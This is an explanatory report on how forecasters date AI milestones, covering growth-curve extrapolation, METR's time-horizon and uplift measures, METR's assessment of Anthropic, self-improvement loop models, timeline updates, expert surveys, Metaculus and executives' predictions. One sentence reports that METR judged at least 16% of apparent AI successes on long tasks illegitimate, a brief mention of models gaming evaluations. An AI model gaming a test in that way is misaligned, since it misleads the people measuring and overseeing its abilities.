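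Measurements of AI progress also cannot show in advance whether growth will reach infinity on a finite date. Suppose a measure of ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. That is faster than exponential growth, but if the pattern continued, the measure would still be finite on every date. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on how it grows at every later size, so a finite run of data can confirm or rule out that outcome only if the forecaster assumes a formula for the curve.

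Noise makes this worse when estimates are near the threshold. AI progress can keep accelerating without more computing hardware or researchers only if two returns both exceed 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates one of them at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

An infinite value of A can also be unremarkable. If A is the average time a system works before making a mistake, it becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on that kind of task. Ord warns that such a system might still lack important abilities, such as creativity or the capacity to keep learning.

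### From a curve to a real date

The date also depends on which period of history the forecaster uses. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the population exercise with data up to 2023 and found that no single curve fit the whole record. Growth became much faster around 1700, which he attributes to industry and fossil fuels, and slowed after 2000.

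| Fit | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, 1 to 1958 | 2026 |
| Yakovenko, earlier period | Population, 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko, later period | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |
| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 (median) |

Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Elizabeth I of England could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 110 years. Yakovenko's fit to the data up to 1700, about a century after her death, gives a date more than 1,100 years from theirs. Even the modern data fit a range of dates. He reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the year when population becomes infinite, and that the resulting curves all came close to the simple form von Foerster found.

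The date at which a curve becomes infinite also doesn't show whether the quantity will rise or fall. Yakovenko predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, the same year in which his curve for 1700 to 2000 becomes infinite. That prediction is doubtful. *Growing or shrinking?* (Foxen, 2024) reports a UN projection of a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the UN's figure for 2026 already exceeds 8.23 billion, although Yakovenko used World Bank data, which are slightly lower. Roodman found a similar ambiguity for output. When he added natural resources to a simulated economy, explosive growth used them up and the economy collapsed.

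A date such as 2047 is therefore best understood as the date by which the curve must have stopped describing the world. The economic effects would come earlier, as in Davidson's estimate of 30% growth by 2043, or might not come at all. The historical record supports the more general claim that the economy's growth rate has risen greatly before and could do so again. That is a reason to take a transformation seriously, but it doesn't establish a year by which taxes or welfare must change.

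A curve is more useful for the growth rate it implies in each year than for the date it gives, because people can check the rate long before the date arrives. In the two decades before 2020, world output grew much more slowly than a curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies. Growth could still jump suddenly, as Hanson describes, but the timing would depend on when the technology behind the jump arrived, which can't be worked out from past figures for population and output.

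## Dates from AI capability trends and AI-run research

Today's earliest forecast dates come from measurements of AI systems rather than from the price of computing or the history of world output. A forecaster picks a measure of AI ability and works out how fast it is rising, then chooses the level that would count as automating some kind of work, usually programming or AI research, and extends the trend to that level. Most forecasters also move the date earlier because they expect AI to speed up AI research.

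An older method compared AI with biological brains. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system. She based this partly on the computing a brain does while a person grows up and the computing that nervous systems did over evolution. Her median forecast for the system's arrival was around 2050. Kurzweil also took his target from the brain, but he estimated the computing needed to run a system rather than to train one.

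### METR's time horizon

The most widely used trend now comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so a system with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The system may finish them much faster.

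METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be closer to three to five months, but it had only six data points for that estimate. A revision in January 2026 added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and showed faster growth. Tadepalli now gives the doubling time as four to seven months, and doubling every four months means growing eightfold a year.

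Forecasters disagree about whether the faster pace will last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 commentary on METR's revision, predicts a slower pace by 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending.

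To get a date from the trend, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon would count as automation. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had been requiring a horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, and cut this to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

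Public models had an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half in early 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take 10.4 more doublings. That would happen in the second half of 2029 if each doubling took four months, or in 2032 if each took seven. Requiring a three-year horizon instead would add six to eleven months. The AI Futures Project's full model also lets AI speed up research, which is one reason Kokotajlo's April 2026 median of mid-2028 was earlier than any of these dates.

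The measure is least reliable for the long tasks that matter most to such a forecast. METR can determine a horizon precisely only if the system fails some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In early 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 61. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. METR also reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert.

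METR's tasks are also well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much human work, so a measured horizon can understate AI ability as well as overstate it. Cotra, who now works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take people weeks or months, while their measured horizons were still in hours. Those jobs had unusually clear specifications. Cotra doubted that METR could build new tasks long enough for the next models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues confirmed in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

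### From uplift to a date

Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project began looking for other measures. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers at AI companies.

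Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help at all. If U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift at the Automated Coder and D is the doubling time in months, then

months remaining = D × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x today, an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. That quantity must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months from mid-August 2026, or May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it takes 15 months and the date is November 2027. The table also shows the dates for other values of the two uplift estimates, counting from the same date.

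| Uplift today | Uplift at Automated Coder | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 20x | 10 months | early 2030 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | May 2029 |

Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the median value in the group's full model, adds less than four months to the forecast. The forecast depends much more on today's uplift and the doubling time, which are both hard to measure.

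The lowest figures for today's uplift come from a METR study of software developers, which found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR (2026) considers this probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the study that they did not want to do without AI. The highest figure comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, whose average answer was 4x. Redwood Research disputes that answer in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and estimates a speed-up of about 1.55x for research labour as a whole and 1.75x for engineering. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to judge their own speed-up.

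METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate researchers' uplift from their output rather than from self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) found that every standard economic model he applied to this increase gave an uplift above 2x for researchers, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kokotajlo's 2x is therefore a reasonable judgement from mixed evidence.

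The 3.5-month doubling time for uplift minus one is based on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the later answers, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to other forecasters who thought growth was slower. The doubling time is still correct if staff always exaggerate uplift minus one by the same proportion, but the true doubling time is longer if they exaggerate more as enthusiasm for AI grows.

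### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published evidence from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

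METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on more than 40 benchmarks into one score. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

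When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

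Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The 80% figure in particular depends on METR's judgement of evidence that the public has not seen.

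The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's acceleration may instead come from the same improvement in training that OpenAI made earlier. OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's scores sped up once, but the best scores across the industry did not speed up twice.

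This would explain why METR's figure falls when it includes other developers, and it fits Epoch AI's finding about reasoning models. It does not explain why METR, after seeing internal data, thought AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration. The two accounts lead to different forecasts because a better training method raises the pace once, whereas help from AI should keep increasing as the models improve. If Anthropic's pace continues to rise through 2027 without a new training method or a faster increase in computing, nostalgebraist's explanation will become much less plausible.

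### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different record, which gave the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen, expressed as the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between. It is another way to express the loss from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text.

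Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

The jump may have a cause other than AI. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that it fits what people already knew about OpenAI. The company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving together. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of human research to computing capacity that it had not yet used for pretraining. A straight line through the recent points would then reflect OpenAI catching up, and the pace should fall once it has caught up.

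Loss also leaves out part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but notes that it does not reflect what models learn later through reinforcement learning. Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR hypothesis that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use several output tokens, the units of text a model produces. METR described the note containing this hypothesis as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

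The loss record is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026. It is weak evidence about when AI will automate research, because nobody has established what loss would correspond to an Automated Coder, so forecasters cannot extrapolate the loss trend to a date.

### Whether the research loop sustains itself

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be helping researchers by much more than 2x. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She did not work on METR's assessment of Anthropic or see the unredacted version. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally,

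speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computing).

If the computing available for experiments stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises this estimate to roughly 10x, close to the 12x that Anthropic staff informally report. She calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the speed-up keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year.

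This would also move the August calculation's date for the Automated Coder thirteen months earlier, to April 2027. Starting from 10x in November 2026, the same formula leaves 1.1 doublings before 20x, at five months each. Cotra's figure covers all research labour, and uplift for coding alone would presumably be higher.

But Cotra's equation also limits how much extra labour can speed up progress, because companies that automate much of the thinking in research still have to wait for experiments to run. With experimental computing fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour would make algorithms improve only ten times as fast. Overall progress would speed up by less than that, because it also depends on training compute.

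Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing. They express each link in the loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another produces. Suppose that

- a is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate of further improvement, which is usually below 1 because ideas get harder to find;
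- b is the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities;
- c is the effect of AI capabilities on the rate of algorithmic improvement.

Progress keeps accelerating if a + bc > 1. This is the same threshold as r = 1 in the growth equation, with AI's contribution to research shown separately.

Using the ECI as the measure of capability, they calculate that the loop can sustain an acceleration only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. In September 2026 their rough estimate was about 9%, based on the uplift that engineers reported, so the loop was too weak, but they thought it was getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from broad ones useful throughout the economy. A loop could accelerate the narrow kind without making AI much better at most paid work.

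Tadepalli reaches a similarly uncertain answer with a different model. In his model, returns must exceed 1 for both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the research output that each unit of computing produces on those tasks. Neither can make up for the other. For example, an AI that can do every task achieves little if there is only enough computing to run a few copies. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations, ranging from none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress to 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training, two of the main reasons why the loop might stall.

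METR's assessment strengthens the case for a feedback loop in AI research but does not settle it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling of Anthropic's pace as evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour is almost useless without more computing power. The doubling does not test the more moderate view that computing power would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and researchers could not find those without bigger training runs. Davidson updated strongly towards earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, which "could still go either way".

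### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project's repeated forecasts show how sensitive this kind of date is. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows that year. The group's later forecasts moved these dates further away, then closer again.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
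|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited METR's revised data, strong results from new models, a shorter doubling time and Kokotajlo's lower requirement for automation. They also considered their own scoring of *AI 2027*'s predictions. The ranges around the August medians are very wide. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

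The last row of the table covers a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is the point at which a company would prefer having only automated researchers to having the best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, reports that all its authors now thought it would probably happen in 2027. The largest single reason was METR's assessment, which they read as showing a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. That put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

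They checked the new date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in AI's research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

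The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because these methods rely heavily on Anthropic's own data or METR's interpretation of them. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, most of the dates move later together. The February 2027 result also depends on a model that, in August, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, even in its most aggressive version. Keeping only the rare runs that match the speed-up assumes that the rest of the model is sound, although it had just failed to predict the most important measurement. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusions.

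Another of the group's milestones, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, matters more for wages and taxes. It would match or beat the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. The group gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Employers would then take more time to adopt it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a slightly later date for AI that improves itself. In a 2026 lecture at Oxford, published in *Import AI 458* (Clark 2026), he predicted that in December 2028 AI systems would be able to design their own successors autonomously. He compares this to a 3D printer that can print a finer print head for itself. He argues that capabilities have grown fairly predictably with computing and data, and that companies have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing facilities. He doesn't show how he calculated the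 December date, so it is a judgement by someone with inside knowledge and a stake in Anthropic's success.

Lifland and colleagues also assume in their forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In August they made the forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, and in November they excluded any substantial deliberate slowdown. Yet they recommended that companies pause or pace their work, because they think the companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made a similar proposal. Under his plan, as Kaplan describes it, each company would stop at agreed limits, based partly on pretraining loss, until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough to continue. In a joint statement that Clark reproduced, signatories including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence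 ask for the option to buy time.

A government planning reforms needs a probability that accounts for the chance of such a slowdown. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if companies go as fast as they can, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that. The overall chance is then 45%, and 2027 is no longer the median year.

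## Surveys, expert panels and prediction markets

Another way to forecast a date is to ask many people when a milestone will arrive and combine their answers. The result depends on who answers, how the question defines the milestone and how the organisers combine the answers.

The combined figure is usually a median, which can hide disagreement within the group. Suppose four forecasters expect AGI in 2030 and five expect it in 2090. The median is 2090. If one of the five switches to 2030, the median moves sixty years earlier, although the other eight have not changed their forecasts.

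### The AI Impacts survey

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues emailed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They published the results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the most recent large expert survey.

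Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and the probability that a milestone would be reached by then. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the group's forecast. For machines that outperform people at every task, the average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching the milestone to rise to 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 or 40 years. The first group's answers put the 50% date 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. Respondents received one form or the other at random, so the difference comes from the wording. The published date of 2047 combines the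 two.

The surveys' forecast date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average.

### The 69-year gap

The same survey gave 2116 as the 50% date for "full automation of labour". The two milestones are very similar:

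- **High-level machine intelligence** exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labour** exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the forecast date for automating all occupations was 69 years later than the date for all tasks.

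Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", which casts doubt on Sarma and colleagues' explanation that adoption time accounts for the gap between 2047 and 2116. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway, but neither year is a forecast of when jobs will disappear.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They suggest a framing effect and point out two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people predicted the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job first may have made full automation seem further away. The gap was also over sixty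 years in 2016 and 2022, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

Survey respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years to human level, which is closer to the survey's figure of 24 years for every task than to its 93 years for every occupation.

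Respondents also expected the world to take time to change after the milestone. Their median answers gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance after thirty years. By these estimates, a government that expects an economic transformation in 2047 is probably expecting it too early.

### LEAP's date of 2050

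The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys a standing group that includes experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

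The median expert thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median estimates were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If one forecaster had given all these median answers, the overall chance of AGI would be 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it would reach 50% in the late 2050s. Quoting 2050 as the panel's 50% date therefore makes AGI sound several years closer than the answers imply.

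Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it does, which implies a 40% chance by 2047. In an earlier tournament, in 2022, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The later estimate is about twice as high, though the two questions differ.

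LEAP asks when more than half of its panellists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be later than when a system first meets the definition. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* raised a similar problem with an earlier question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panellists had predicted which scenario would best match reality, but the Institute had reported their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The Institute agreed to correct this.

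The panel's answers about AI's wider effects suggest that AGI is a poor stand-in for economic transformation. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to agriculture's. That is higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039, although the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians. Many panellists seem to think AI could transform society before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI.

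### Metaculus

Metaculus is a public forecasting website. People often group it with prediction markets, but its forecasters submit probabilities instead of trading. Two of its questions are especially popular.

Anthony (2020) set the easier milestone in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029, so at least a quarter of the probability lay on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought an existing system met the rules, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

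Barnett (2020) set the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A single software system must satisfy every condition, and at least some people must be able to satisfy each one. According to a copy of the question on another site, one condition is a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and deliberately ask difficult questions. Sarma and colleagues add that Metaculus's rules can include a robotics requirement. The median forecast on 26 October was 8 November 2030, with the middle half from March 2028 to October 2036.

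A system could meet this standard but be too expensive, or too unreliable in some professions, to satisfy LEAP. Another system could satisfy LEAP but be unable to control a robot.

The median forecast for the arrival of general AI has moved in both directions. In February 2025 it was April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). By October 2025 it had moved to the middle or second half of 2033. Longterm Wiki recorded September 2032 in March 2026, and by October 2026 the median was late 2030. The forecast date moved rapidly closer over the last year of this period, but over the full twenty months it moved seven months later. The number of forecasters also grew from about 1,500 to 1,900, so the changes may partly reflect new participants.

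The medians are not always consistent. The median answer to a third question, how long superintelligence will take after weakly general AI, is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Only 357 people had answered the third question, so the site's medians should not be read as one group's timetable.

### What company leaders say

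Heads of AI companies usually give earlier dates and rarely attach probabilities to them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind brought his forecast closer several times in 2026. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he thought AGI very likely within five years. In May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quoted him saying it could take four years or less. He said three to five years in June and two to three in October, which means late 2028 to late 2029.

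His forecasts have shortened by more than the time that passed between them. Between June and October, the later end of his range moved from mid-2031 to late 2029. His standard for AGI is also demanding. Kanchwala reports that he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. But "two to three years" could mean even odds or near certainty, so it is not necessarily a median.

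On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. "Minimal AGI" sounds like a lower standard than Hassabis's, so the two founders may disagree less than their dates suggest.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic used another definition in January 2025. According to Kanchwala, he expected AI to surpass nearly everyone at nearly every task in two or three years, that is, by early 2028.

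OpenAI's Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) also cites OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang of Nvidia claimed that AGI had arrived but, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), added that AI agents still had no chance of building a trillion-dollar Nvidia by themselves.

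Investors also make forecasts without defining their terms. In October 2026, Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich gave no definition, so nobody can say what would make the prediction wrong.

### The dates side by side

| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Median | Spread |
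|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Beats top professionals at most non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
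| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | 2047, if before 2100 | Not reported |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | 25% by September 2026, 75% by November 2029 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | General AI, including a two-hour Turing test | November 2030 | 25% by March 2028, 75% by October 2036 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | None; said 2027 to early 2028 | None |
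| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | None; said late 2028 to late 2029 | None |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | 65% before 2028 |

Of these forecasts, only Legg's came after all the AI results of autumn 2026 described here. The AI Impacts and LEAP answers came before GPT-6 Astra. Hassabis's statement and the Metaculus medians came after it, but before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists that proof among several major results from ten days in November.

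This matters most for LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. The panel's 2050 date is the latest available, but its members may no longer hold it.

### Why the dates disagree

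Different definitions explain part of the disagreement. On Metaculus, the forecast date for general AI is a little over three years later than the one for weakly general AI. In the AI Impacts survey, a seemingly minor change in definition moves the date back by 69 years. A longer list of requirements does not always produce a proportionally later date, so forecasts of one milestone cannot be reliably converted into forecasts of another.

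The results also depend on who responds. The AI Impacts survey covered people who publish AI research, of whom only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. LEAP draws on a broader group. Its *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 staff at policy think tanks. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, so people with a strong interest in AI are probably overrepresented.

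Company leaders have seen unreleased systems, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade. Those incentives are a reason to treat their forecasts with caution, but don't prove that they exaggerate. Todd (2026) judged in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous eighteen months.

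Asking different groups the same question is the cleanest way to test whether forecasts depend on who is asked. LEAP's experts and superforecasters differed by only three years on when AGI would arrive. They differed more, relative to how far away the forecast dates were, on when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's measure. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

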